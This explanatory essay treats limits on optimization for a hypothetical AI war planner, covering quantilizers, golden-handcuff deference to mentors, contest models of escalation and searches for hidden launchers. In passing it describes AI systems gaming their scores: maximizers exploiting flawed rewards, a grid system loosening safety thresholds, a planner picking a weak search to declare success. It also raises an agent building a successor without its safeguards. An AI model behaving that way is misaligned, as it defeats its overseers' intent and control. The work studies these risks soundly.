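Dividing by q makes the probabilities of the kept plans add up to 1. A plan that lies across the cut-off gets the leftover probability, and all plans below it get zero. If q is 1, the system imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to plans in the base distribution.

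This rule limits harms that the designers never thought of. Let h(a) be the harm that plan a causes and the score ignores, where h(a) is never negative. No plan is more than 1/q times as likely under the quantilizer as under the base distribution, so

E_Q[h] = Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)h(a) = (1/q) E_D[h].

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the staff's plans were used unranked, or ten times when q = 0.1. The proof doesn't require anyone to know what h is, whereas a penalty on force works only for the means that somebody remembered to penalize.

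No other rule achieves a higher expected score with the same guarantee. If a rule chose some plan more than ten times as often as the staff would, and that plan were the only harmful one, the expected harm would exceed the tenfold limit. Each plan's probability must therefore be capped at ten times its base probability. A quantilizer achieves the highest expected score under those caps by giving the top-ranked plan as much probability as its cap allows, then the next plan, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

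### The strait with a staff's plans

Suppose the staffs' plans for reopening the strait use between 11 and 60 packages, with each number equally common. Force carries no penalty, so ranking the plans by success probability also ranks them by force. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps the five plans that use 56 to 60 packages. It uses 58 packages on average and has a 99.7 percent chance of success, compared with 35.5 packages and a 93 percent chance for the staffs.

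The planner therefore chooses plans that are forceful by human standards, but never more forceful than any a human staff would make. It never sends 61 packages, because no staff would. A maximizer would send all 100 to gain another 0.3 percentage points.

The limit comes entirely from the base distribution. If the designers instead gave every number of packages from 1 to 100 equal probability, the top tenth would be 91 to 100. The power-seeking result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* also covers quantilizers with a uniform base distribution.

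A penalty on force works well with a quantilizer. If each package carries a penalty of 0.005, the five best staff plans use 28 to 32 packages, close to the 30 that a maximizer would use with the same penalty. The quantilizer also offers some protection when the list of penalties is incomplete. If the designers leave the coastal missiles off that list, for example, and one staff plan in 1,000 relies on them, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses such a plan at most 1 time in 100.

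The same reasoning applies to handing the task to a maximizer, which was a weakness of satisficing. According to MIRI, a quantilizer will avoid such delegation if it is bizarre under the base distribution. That protection could weaken if staffs that now use language models to draft text start handing whole problems to optimizing software, because the base distribution would then include plans that do so.

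### Rare disasters and repeated decisions

Suppose one staff plan in 10,000 would set off a general war. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer could choose such a plan up to once in 1,000 times. Over 100 independent decisions, the chance of at least one general war could reach

1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 9.5 percent,

compared with about 1 percent for the human staffs. With q = 0.01, the limit for a single decision would be 1 in 100, and over 100 decisions it would be about 63 percent.

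These figures are upper limits, reached only if all the dangerous plans rank in the fraction the quantilizer keeps. If dangerous plans are equally common at every rank, the quantilizer causes no more wars than the staffs would, and if they all rank near the bottom, it causes none. In war, though, a plan may be dangerous for the same reason it scores well. A surprise attack on the enemy's command posts could be the most reliable way to stop the launchers from firing and also the most likely way to start a general war.

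The guarantee also assumes that a plan does the same harm whether a staff or the quantilizer chooses it. Attacks with 60 packages make up one in 50 staff plans but one in five of the quantilizer's choices. An enemy that noticed the difference might prepare for such attacks or strike first, and the same plan would then do more harm than when staffs chose it.

### Sequences of small steps

The limit is much weaker when harm comes from a series of decisions. If the quantilizer samples each step separately, each step in a harmful sequence can be up to 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. For a sequence of n steps, the limit is

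(1/q)^n

times the base probability. With q = 0.1 and six steps, that is a factor of a million.

Suppose six escalations in a row would lead to general war, and a human staff would escalate one time in ten at each step. The staff would then start a war once in a million campaigns. If escalation always gives the best chance of reopening the strait, it makes up exactly the top tenth of the choices at each step. The quantilizer then escalates every time, so war is certain even though no single choice is outside normal human practice.

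Smaller changes can add up in the same way. Suppose a staff reviews the campaign each week and is equally likely to propose any number of packages from ten fewer to ten more than the week before. With human staffs, the number would drift up and down with no overall trend. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would almost always add nine or ten packages each week, and starting from 35 it would reach the limit of 100 in about seven weeks.

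Designers can restore the tenfold limit by having the system choose a plan for the whole campaign at once, including its responses to what the enemy might do. The six escalations would then have a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. But this requires a base distribution of complete campaign plans, which is much harder to build than a collection of plans for single attacks. It also gives the planner less room to improve on the staffs, since it selects only once instead of at every step.

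### The base distribution in a war

Armed forces would have few real cases to draw on. Suppose a staff has records of 50 comparable operations, none of which led to disaster. If the true rate of disaster were 5.8 percent, 50 operations would still pass without one about one time in twenty. The staff therefore can't rule out a rate of nearly 6 percent, which the quantilizer could raise to 58 percent with q = 0.1. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the staff would need about 30,000 operations without a disaster.

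Wargames and training exercises could supply more plans. But officers may take risks in an exercise that they would avoid with real lives at stake, and the planner's guarantee would then be relative to how officers behave in exercises.

A language model trained on staff plans could also generate as many new plans as the planner needs. But the quantilizer can multiply the model's errors, just as it can multiply the staff's own mistakes. If the model produces, once in 1,000 times, an absurd plan that no real staff would ever write, the quantilizer could select that plan once in 100 times.

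Human staffs can also propose escalatory plans. After the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged President John F. Kennedy to begin with a surprise air strike. He chose a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw the missiles. American officials learned only decades later that Soviet troops on the island also had tactical nuclear weapons. A base distribution built from the Chiefs' advice would have contained mostly air strikes. Even if it had included the blockade, a planner that scored options by how certain they were to remove the missiles would probably have ranked it low.

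Designers could remove plans they consider reckless before the quantilizer ranks the rest. They would then depend on recognizing recklessness in advance, and the tenfold limit would apply to any reckless plans they missed.

An enemy can also create situations that no staff has faced. If all the recorded plans deal with missile launchers on the shore and the enemy closes the strait with underwater drones, none of the plans are relevant. The planner must then either stop or treat the new problem like an old one. If it does the latter, resembling human practice no longer makes its plan safe, because a plan that is ordinary in one situation can be extreme in another.

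### Building one

*Quantilization*, an entry on the AI and rationality forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* on Forethought's newsletter, one of the idea's proposers likewise said that how developers would train such an AI is an open problem.

A rough version of a quantilizer needs no special training if a trusted source of plans already exists. A program could draw ten plans and pick the one with the best score, much as a commander might ask ten staffs for a plan and take the most promising one. Any given plan is at most ten times as likely to appear among the ten as in a single draw, so this method has the same tenfold limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. In the strait illustration, it uses 56 packages on average.

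*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studied an agent that learns by trial and error and whose observed reward is sometimes false. The agent wanders at random until it has visited every state, then chooses at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. This works if genuine high-reward states greatly outnumber states whose high reward is false. But the agent would have to visit the disastrous states too, so a military planner could learn this way only in simulation.

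### When the guarantee fails

Carey asks what happens when a score leaves out benefits as well as harms. He splits a plan's true value into the score the designers wrote and an unknown remainder. He assumes that the people who supply the plans are careful enough that the remainder averages at least −k across their plans.

If the remainder can never be positive, a quantilizer's true value is at least its expected score minus k/q. Carey extends this, with a weaker guarantee, to remainders that can be positive up to a fixed limit. He shows that a quantilizer still has the best guarantee of any method in that case. If the remainder has a lower limit but no upper one, either plain optimization or plain imitation has the best guarantee. If it has neither limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

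Benefits that the score omits cause this trouble because they can offset omitted harms in the average. Suppose the score ignores a port that half of the staff's plans protect (worth +1) and half wreck (worth −1). The average is zero, so the plans seem to do no harm on balance. If the plans that wreck the port also have the best chance of reopening the strait, the quantilizer picks only those and the average falls to −1. The tenfold limit still holds for damage alone, but not for damage minus benefits. Staff plans often have benefits that a score would omit, such as reassuring an ally or leaving the enemy a way to back down.

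### Experiments from 2019

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple simulated tasks. In each, he gave the systems a misleading score and judged them by a separate measure of true performance. He compared quantilizers with systems that imitated all the human demonstrations and with systems trained to maximize the misleading score.

In the first task, a car had to climb out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the score rewarded it for being far to the right. The maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning, so the maximizer leaned forward and fell over. The third was a pinball game in which players can collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The maximizer used this trick, which Carey counted against a system's true performance.

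The quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three tasks, but they beat plain imitation only on the hopping task. There, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation, while those with larger values of q barely improved on it. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore more favourable than the paper's detailed results.

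The theory gave a guarantee only for the pinball task, because its hidden penalty could never be positive, but the quantilizers did best on the hopping task. Carey points out that his systems had only samples from the base distribution and learned only an approximation of the quantilizer's rule. He used small neural networks and between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations per task, so the experiments show that the idea can work in simple games but provide little evidence about current AI systems.

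### What restraint costs in performance

In the strait illustration, restraint loses very little value because the staffs' plans already work well. Suppose their plans cause an average hidden harm of 0.01, on the scale where an open strait is worth 1. Carey's formula then gives a guaranteed value for each choice of q.

| Fraction kept (illustration) | Packages | Average chance of success | Most hidden harm possible on average | Guaranteed value |
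|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 11–60 | 93.1% | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 36–60 | 98.9% | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 56–60 | 99.7% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 60 | 99.8% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Keeping the better half of the plans gives a higher guarantee than keeping only the top tenth. Narrowing to the top tenth raises the chance of success by less than one percentage point but multiplies the possible hidden harm by five. A quantilizer can therefore keep a large fraction of the plans when a limited end state makes good plans common.

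The tradeoff is much worse when good plans are rare. If only one staff plan in a million would reopen the strait, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose such a plan at most once in 100,000 tries. Choosing one reliably would require lowering q to about one in a million, which would raise the limit on harm to a million times the staffs' level. Yet finding plans that people would almost never think of is one of the main reasons to use a more capable system. In 2025, Google DeepMind judged that limited optimization reduces performance too much.

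MIRI's summary mentions a possible way to reduce the loss of performance, which Taylor called targeted impact. The designers specify a restricted domain in which the system must have a low impact and let it optimize more freely elsewhere. For the strait planner, they might keep its choice of targets close to human practice and let it optimize flight routes and refuelling. Somebody would then have to know which choices are dangerous, which is part of the problem that quantilizers avoid.

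It is also unclear how to tell when a system is optimizing too hard. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that a score always differs somewhat from what its designers intend, and that a trained system never satisfies the written score exactly. With enough optimization, either gap can make further improvement on the score harmful. They conclude that developers can't locate the point where this happens in advance and therefore need a principled limit on optimization, but their argument doesn't supply one. A quantilizer's designers could derive a limit from the harm they are willing to accept, but only if they knew how much harm the staffs' own plans cause.

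War would also create pressure to relax any limit. A force that expects its opponent to use maximizing planners may decide that sampling from the better half of its plans is too risky, and a commander who is losing could reduce q by changing a single setting.

### A proof about highly capable maximizers

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a mathematical case for limiting how hard a system optimizes. It covers objectives that depend only on outcomes, including both open-ended aims and limited end states.

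Marklund and colleagues model designers who give an agent a fixed objective that approximates their true preferences. The agent knows its environment and picks the policy that maximizes the objective. The researchers measure the result against a system that acts without any knowledge of the world or of what people want, such as a robot with random controls that falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. A highly capable agent pursuing an arbitrary goal would do far more damage. They place a safety threshold between the two and call performance below it catastrophic.

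Their main theorem gives the least information about the designers' preferences that the objective must contain for the agent to stay above the threshold. In simplified form,

information ≥ (1/p) × d.

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome named in advance, averaged over the environments it might face. The factor d measures how much better than an arbitrary outcome the result has to be, and it grows with the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome. The factor 1/p is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designers have to describe, because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

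Marklund and colleagues suggest that for an AI system maintaining a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes of data, and a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. In their example of a failure, a system is told to reduce outages on an electricity grid. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which makes a catastrophic blackout more likely.

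The size of the requirement depends heavily on numbers nobody has measured. If the safety threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary goal gives about 0.01, and p is one in a million, then d is about 2.3 bits and the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes. Designers could easily supply that much. The theorem is alarming only when safe outcomes are extremely rare or any particular outcome is extremely hard to attain.

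The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A planner that learned not to bomb one crowded port would learn nothing about the next. A second theorem allows groups of similar outcomes to share a value, so one lesson could cover all crowded ports. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable under the same conditions, and the designers would still need a long list of groups. They leave other kinds of generalization to future work. The first theorem also requires a fixed objective, so it doesn't cover a planner whose commanders correct its aims during an operation.

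A third theorem, Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents that optimize less because they maximize their score minus a penalty for departing from simple, uninformed behaviour. However little information the designers provide, some objective and some amount of optimization give a better result than uninformed behaviour alone. The proof assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some uninformed policies turn out better than others. It does not provide a way to find that objective or amount of optimization.

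This penalty works much like a quantilizer. It multiplies the base probability of each policy by e^(λs), where s is the policy's expected score and λ is the strength of optimization, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no policy becomes more than e^λ times as likely as before, so λ = 2.3 gives the same tenfold cap as q = 0.1. Developers often use a similar penalty to keep a language model close to its earlier version during further training. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting a system's capabilities in such ways also limits the value it can produce.

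### Handing control back when the situation is new

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) propose an agent that optimizes fully in familiar situations and hands control to a trusted mentor in unfamiliar ones. The mentor could be a human operator or another AI system. In the strait, it could be the human planning staff.

The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its designers make it believe that a reward as low as −L is possible, where L is large. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from a new scheme and a great deal to lose. If it assigns probability p to the worst reward from now on, the value it expects is at most

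(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p.

The agent defers to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, which must happen once p reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, the agent defers if it assigns even a 1-in-500 probability to permanent disaster. This works much like a concave value curve, but it especially deters unfamiliar actions, because the agent's past experience can't rule out that they will lead to disaster.

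Ebtekar and Cohen prove one result about safety and another about performance. The safety result concerns events that a short computer program could recognize from the record of what has happened. If L is large enough, the optimizing part of the agent never causes such an event before a mentor has caused it. The required L doubles with each additional bit in the program's length, so a program 20 bits longer requires an L about a million times larger.

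A strike on a neutral country might be simple enough to describe in this way, in which case the planner would not order one if no staff ever had. Writing a short program that recognizes when an attack has crossed a line the enemy has kept secret is much harder. The protection also weakens the first time a mentor causes an event and each time the event recurs. If a staff struck neutral territory several times, such strikes would gradually become familiar to the planner.

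According to the performance result, the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step, while calling on mentors less and less often. Besides the handovers caused by doubt, mentors take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. The chance of such a random handover starting at step t is t^(−1/3), which is still about 22 percent at the hundredth step and falls to 1 percent at the millionth. The method is therefore better suited to a system that makes many decisions than to a war with a few dozen major ones.

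Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer can run the agent exactly as they define it, and that they have not tested an approximation. They also acknowledge that the agent avoids harmless novelties, so it may be unable to achieve results beyond its mentors' abilities. A planner built this way might never find an unusual but peaceful means of reopening the strait.

The approach also depends on the mentors being safe, even when they take over a situation that the agent has created. A human staff might receive control after the aircraft have left and the enemy has begun to respond, when it no longer has a safe option. Control of the original agent may not be enough either. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the agent might create a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be powerless to stop.

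## When the enemy answers each increase in force

In the strait illustration, 30 packages gave a 95 percent chance of success because the enemy's forces stayed the same however many aircraft the planner sent. A real enemy would bring up more launchers, move air defences to the coast or ask an ally for help. The planner's chance of success then depends on what both sides do, so a standard that looks modest can require a very large force.

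### A contest in place of the fixed curve

Economists describe such struggles with a contest function, a formula for each side's chance of winning given both sides' efforts. The best known comes from Gordon Tullock's essay *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), about people who spend resources competing for a privilege such as a monopoly. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) pointed out that combat, lawsuits and election campaigns have the same structure. In *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) describe Tullock's formula as widely used in their field.

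If the planner sends x packages and the enemy's force is worth y packages, the simplest form of the formula gives the planner a success probability of

P = x/(x + y).

The enemy succeeds, by keeping the strait closed, with the remaining probability, y/(x + y). Equal forces give each side an even chance. To reach a standard s, the planner needs

x = y × s/(1 − s),

which is 19 times the enemy's force when s is 0.95. Against an enemy with 10 packages, the planner would need 190. Its actual 100 would meet the standard only against an enemy with about five.

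Each additional "nine" in the chance of success also takes far more force than it did on the fixed curve, where cutting the chance of failure to a tenth took another 23 packages. In the contest, the same cut multiplies the total number of packages by about ten, because a 99 percent chance of success requires 99 times the enemy's force and a 99.9 percent chance requires 999 times.

These multiples depend on how decisive an advantage in numbers is, which the general formula represents by raising x and y to a power m. With m = 3, a 95 percent chance of winning requires only 2.7 times the enemy's force, while with m = 0.5 it requires 361 times. If m grows without limit, the larger side always wins, as in Lanchester's equations. The calculations below keep m at 1.

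### Two sides that both insist on 60 percent

Suppose both sides satisfice with a standard of 60 percent. Each uses the least force that meets its standard and treats the other's current force as fixed, so each needs 1.5 times what the other has. If the enemy starts with 10 packages, the planner sends 15. The enemy answers with 22.5, the planner with 33.8, the enemy with 50.6 and the planner with 75.9.

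The escalation ends only when one side has no more force to commit. If the enemy also has 100 packages, both sides soon commit everything, and each has a 50 percent chance of success, the same as if each had committed 10. Neither has met its standard, so each has a reason to look for more force. Using the neutral neighbour's airfield would give the planner 120 packages and a 55 percent chance, still short of its 60 percent standard.

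A planner that looks further ahead may do something worse than escalate step by step. It can predict that the enemy will answer any force of up to about 67 packages with 1.5 times as many, leaving the planner with a 40 percent chance of success. Only plans the enemy can't answer meet its standard, such as sending 150 packages at once or destroying the enemy's reserves before they reach the coast. A planner told to report when no plan meets its standard could do so before any aircraft took off.

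A hard cap on one side's force also stops the escalation. If the planner is capped at 30 packages, the enemy goes to 45, which meets its own standard, and neither side adds more. But the planner then has only a 40 percent chance of reopening the strait.

### Which aims fit together

If both sides lower their standard to a 40 percent chance of success, each needs only two thirds of the other's force. Against an enemy with 10 packages, the planner sends 6.7. This gives the planner a 40 percent chance and the enemy 60 percent, so both are satisfied. The enemy could even reduce its force to 4.4, and the planner could reduce its own in response. Both sides would be satisfied even if neither sent any forces, because the model then gives each an even chance.

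The two sides' chances of success add up to 100 percent, so both can meet their standards only if those standards add up to 100 percent or less. A more decisive kind of fighting, or an advantage for the defender, changes how much force each side needs but not this condition. A planner with the 95 percent standard can therefore reach a stable balance only with an enemy that accepts a 5 percent chance of getting what it wants.

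Before the First World War, Britain and Germany set standards of this kind for their battle fleets. In 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, announced that Britain would keep 60 percent more dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships, than Germany. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who had built up the German fleet, had aimed for two German ships to every three British ones. Both countries could not meet their targets at once. If Germany had 20 ships, Britain would need 32, and Germany would then need more than 21. In 1913 Tirpitz said he could accept ten ships to Britain's sixteen, which matched Churchill's standard exactly. The naval race eased, but Germany was also shifting money to its army, and the two countries were at war the next year.

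The condition on standards holds because the planner and the enemy want opposite things. Suppose the enemy closed the strait mainly to keep foreign warships away from its coast. If the planner's end state is free passage for merchant ships only, both sides could have a high chance of success, and neither would need to outmatch the other. The commander would then limit the force used more by choosing an end state the enemy can accept than by lowering the planner's standard from 95 percent to 60. A limited aim of forcing the enemy's government to surrender would have the opposite effect.

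### Two maximizers that pay for force

Now suppose that both sides maximize, with the same penalty of 0.005 per package, and that getting its way is worth 1 to each. The planner's score is

S = x/(x + y) − 0.005x.

The planner gains from adding another package as long as the package raises its probability of success by more than 0.005. If the planner commits x packages and the enemy commits y, the planner stops where y/(x + y)² = 0.005, and the enemy stops where x/(x + y)² = 0.005. Both conditions hold only if x and y are equal, which gives 1/(4x) = 0.005, or 50 packages each.

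At that price the prize is worth 200 packages, so each side stops at 50, a quarter of the prize's value. Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive the same fraction for any prize. They also show that each side commits fewer packages when numbers are less decisive (when m is lower). With m = 0.5, each would stop at 25.

The two sides reach this point by each responding in turn to the other's latest force. If the enemy commits y packages, the planner's best response is √(200y) − y packages.

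| Turn (illustration) | Both insist on 60% | Both accept 40% | Both maximize, with a price of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planner | 15 | 6.7 | 34.7 |
| Enemy | 22.5 | 4.4 | 48.6 |
| Planner | 33.8 | 3.0 | 50.0 |
| Enemy | 50.6 | 2.0 | 50.0 |
| Planner | 75.9 | 1.3 | 50.0 |

The maximizers increase their forces faster at first, but then they stop. The maximizing planner would send at most 50 packages, whatever the enemy sent. If an enemy that ignored costs sent 100, the planner would reduce its force to 41 and accept a 29 percent chance of success. Against 150 it would send 23, and against 200 or more it would send none. A satisficer that required a 60 percent chance of success would need 225 packages against an enemy force of 150.

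Lowering the penalty weakens this kind of restraint more than it did on the fixed curve, where halving the penalty added only seven packages. In the contest, if both sides halve the penalty, both double their forces to 100 packages. If only the planner halves it, the planner sends 89 packages and the enemy sends 44. A commander can cause the same increase by assigning the strait a higher value, so two governments that both call the war vital could still commit everything they have.

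The maximizers also waste half the score they would have with no forces. Each has a 50 percent chance of success either way, but its forces reduce its score from 0.5 to 0.25. Hirshleifer shows that mutual disarmament can't last between two such maximizers under Tullock's formula, because even the smallest force raises a side's chance from 50 percent to 100 against an unarmed enemy. It can last between two satisficers with 40 percent standards, since a 50 percent chance already meets both standards.

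All these results assume that each side calculates its best response correctly, which language models may not do. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) caution in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* that their results for language model agents depend on the prompt, the context and the exact model.

### How a known limit can reassure an enemy

So far each side has reacted only to the other's forces. If the enemy also knows what the planner wants, it may decide it has less to fear. In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argues that every threat needs a matching assurance. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes "And if you stop I won't".

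Under the limited order in the illustration, the enemy can end the attack by letting ships through. Under the open-ended order, the planner would keep destroying launchers even after the strait reopened, so the enemy would gain nothing by giving way and might as well fire its missiles before losing them. Schelling warns that an enemy convinced an attack is coming anyway has more reason to strike first.

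Reopening a strait is a hard case for assurances, because the planner must make the enemy do something. Schelling calls this compellence, as opposed to deterrence, which aims to keep an enemy from acting. A demand to withdraw is less clear than a demand to stay put, because it raises the question of how far. An enemy that withdraws its launchers ten miles also has little proof that the next demand won't be for another ten. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the book, Schelling adds that the victim may need assurance about what the other side does not want.

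Preparing a credible threat can make that assurance harder to believe. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, Pauly (2024) calls this the assurance dilemma and illustrates it with the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme. According to *The Art of Coercion*, Brown University's summary of his later book, strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time, and often fail because the target expects punishment even if it complies. The enemy also sees the aircraft but not the planner's objective, and unless that objective penalises the use of force, the planner sends all 100 packages under either order. Designers could publish the objective, but the enemy could not easily check that the planner was using it.

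Some limits are easier for an enemy to recognize than others. "Limited war requires limits," Schelling (1980) writes in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, and both sides have to recognize them, often without being able to talk. He asked people to imagine two opposing commanders who had to settle on the same boundary without communicating. Most drew it along a river, because the river stood out more than any other line on the map. Every raid would show the enemy a rule against striking anything inland of the coastal road, but the enemy can't observe a success standard of 95 percent or a price of 0.005.

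The enemy must also believe that the aim will stay limited if the campaign succeeds. In June 1950 the United Nations intervened to repel North Korea's invasion of the South. By October its forces had largely driven the invaders out, and they crossed the 38th parallel, the old boundary, to unify the country despite a Chinese warning. China entered the war that month. Allen Whiting's *China Crosses the Yalu* (1960) explained the decision mainly by China's fears for its own security, which suggests that a firmer limit on the UN's aims might have kept China out. Chen Jian's *China's Road to the Korean War* (1994) found that Mao Zedong had wider revolutionary aims and was leaning towards intervention well before the crossing. If so, stopping at the parallel might not have reassured him.

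### How an enemy can exploit a known limit

An enemy that knows the planner's limit also knows how much it must endure or commit. Suppose the strait is worth 200 packages to the planner but 400 to the enemy. If both sides choose their forces at the same time, the enemy sends 89 packages and the planner sends 44, which gives the planner a one-in-three chance of winning. But if the enemy knows how much the planner values the strait and can deploy first, it does better to send 200. The planner then calculates that no force is worth sending, and the strait stays closed without a fight.

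Andrew Mack's *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) makes a similar argument about real conflicts. A war that is limited for a great power may be a struggle for survival for its opponent, which can win by holding out until the great power loses the political will to continue. A planner that gives up once its losses reach a known level would make that strategy easier for an opponent to plan.

An enemy can also keep its attacks just below the level at which the planner would act. If the order defines the strait as open when 95 percent of ships cross without attack, the enemy can attack one ship in 25 indefinitely, and the planner has no reason to respond because its objective is still met. Schelling describes how such trespasses grow through "salami tactics". A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then starts to wade, and no single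 step seems worth a punishment. A blockade suits these tactics because it does little harm on the first day and never produces a single dramatic event that demands a response.

One remedy is to leave the threshold vague. In the 1950s the United States announced that it might or might not respond to an attack on Quemoy, a small Taiwan-held island off the Chinese coast, depending on whether the attack seemed to be part of an assault on Taiwan itself. China shelled the island in 1954 and again in 1958 but didn't invade it. Schelling thinks uncertainty often invites small challenges but can discourage them if a country has a reputation for sometimes reacting when it doesn't have to.

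To give a planner that reputation, its designers would have to program it to overreact at random. An enemy that had stolen a copy of a predictable planner could test thousands of provocations on it and find the largest one that drew no response. Some randomness would make this harder. But an occasional heavy response to a drifting patrol boat could start the war that the limited end state was meant to avoid. Leaving small violations to human commanders would also make the response less predictable, without building overreaction into the planner.

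The arguments for openness and for secrecy mostly concern different facts. Knowing the end state reassures the enemy, especially knowing what it will be allowed to keep. The enemy can exploit knowing what level of losses would make the planner give up and exactly how much harassment the planner will ignore. A government could therefore announce the end state and keep those two thresholds secret, although an enemy that watched the planner for long enough might work them out.

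### What the contest model leaves out

In the model, each side knows exactly how large the other's force is. With standards of 40 percent, each side needs two thirds of what it believes the other has. If both sides instead overestimate the other by more than half, each sends more than the other actually has, and their forces keep growing even though their standards are compatible. Hidden forces would make such errors more likely.

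Tullock's formula may also be the wrong one for a coast. Hirshleifer thinks it suits battles on open, uniform ground with full information, and proposes a second formula for wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors. In that version a side's chance depends on the difference between the forces:

P = 1/(1 + e^(k(y − x))),

where k measures how much each extra package matters. With k = 0.04, a 95 percent chance takes 74 packages more than the enemy has, however many that is. Two sides that both insist on 60 percent still race, but each step adds only about ten packages instead of half as many again.

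Maximizers can also stay at peace under this formula. In Hirshleifer's example, again with k = 0.04, neither side commits any force when the prize is worth 100 units of force to each. When it is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the first commits 66 units and the second submits, committing none and keeping a 7 percent chance of winning. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* finds that this kind of contest always has a single equilibrium, which can be peace, submission, insurgency or war. It identifies advances in weaponry as an important driver of conflict. There is little empirical evidence about which formula is right. In 2007, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate one from data.

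The contest also leaves out bargaining. According to Chang and Luo's *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict* (2017), economists have usually held that opponents with complete information do better to settle than to fight a costly war. But a settlement doesn't necessarily reduce the forces on each side. Garfinkel and Skaperdas consider two sides that divide a prize in proportion to their chances of winning a war over it. Each side arms exactly as much as it would if it expected to fight, because every additional weapon increases its share. In the strait, both sides might still deploy 50 packages and then agree to let half the ships through.

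Garfinkel and Skaperdas also find that a longer time horizon can make war more attractive than settlement. Under a series of short-term settlements, both sides must keep arming, whereas a victory can weaken the enemy for years. So if designers extend a planner's horizon to make it value its surviving aircraft, they could also give it a reason to reject a truce.

Finally, the model has a single prize, while real governments can trade one issue for another. The enemy might reopen the strait in return for an end to sanctions, and the planner would not have to use any packages. A planner that can only choose a number of packages would never propose this. Critics think Schelling's account of war as bargaining also leaves things out. Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* likens it to the theories that the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz rejected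 because they reduced war to a simple model that commanders could always rely on.

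## When nobody can be sure the end state has been reached or will last

The strait example has so far assumed that everyone can see whether the strait is open. Passing ships are easy to count, but the count proves little if the enemy has hidden launchers in tunnels along the shore and is waiting for the aircraft to leave. A commander also wants to know what weapons the enemy still has and what it will do next year. If the order covers the enemy's remaining weapons or future actions, a planner can have reasons to keep fighting after it has apparently succeeded.

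### Searching for something that may not exist

Suppose the order is to reopen the strait and leave the enemy with no missiles that can reach it. After the bombing, the planner estimates a 30 percent chance that some launchers are still hidden. If they exist, a search has an 80 percent chance of finding them, and it never raises a false alarm. The search finds nothing. The chance that launchers remain is then

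(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 7.9 percent.

The numerator is the chance that launchers exist and the search misses them. The denominator adds the 70 percent chance that there was nothing to find. The probability that the launchers are gone is now about 92 percent, short of a 95 percent standard. If a second, equally good and independent search also found nothing, the chance that launchers remain would fall to 1.7 percent.

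But the second search may not be independent. If the enemy has moved its launchers into tunnels that satellites cannot see, another satellite pass will miss whatever the first one missed, and the chance that launchers remain stays at 7.9 percent however often the planner looks. Real cases probably fall between these extremes. Suppose that hidden launchers have a 10 percent chance of being where no satellite could find them, and that the first search still has an 80 percent chance of finding launchers if any remain. Two empty searches then leave a 4.5 percent chance that launchers remain, and even an unlimited number would leave 4.1 percent. A planner that must be 95 percent sure that no launchers remain could stop after the second search, while one that must be 96 percent sure could go on searching forever.

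To get past that limit, the planner needs a different kind of access, such as inspectors in the tunnels or troops holding the coast. If an occupation would find hidden launchers 98 percent of the time, finding none would leave only a 0.9 percent chance that any were there. A planner that must be 95 percent sure there are none therefore has a reason to invade after one empty satellite search, even though it already estimates a 92 percent chance that there are no launchers to find.

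The opposite problem arises if, under the order, the job counts as finished once a search finds nothing. A poor search that detects launchers only 20 percent of the time will find nothing 94 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the better search. A planner that chose its own searches would score higher by choosing the poor one, so somebody else should choose the search method.

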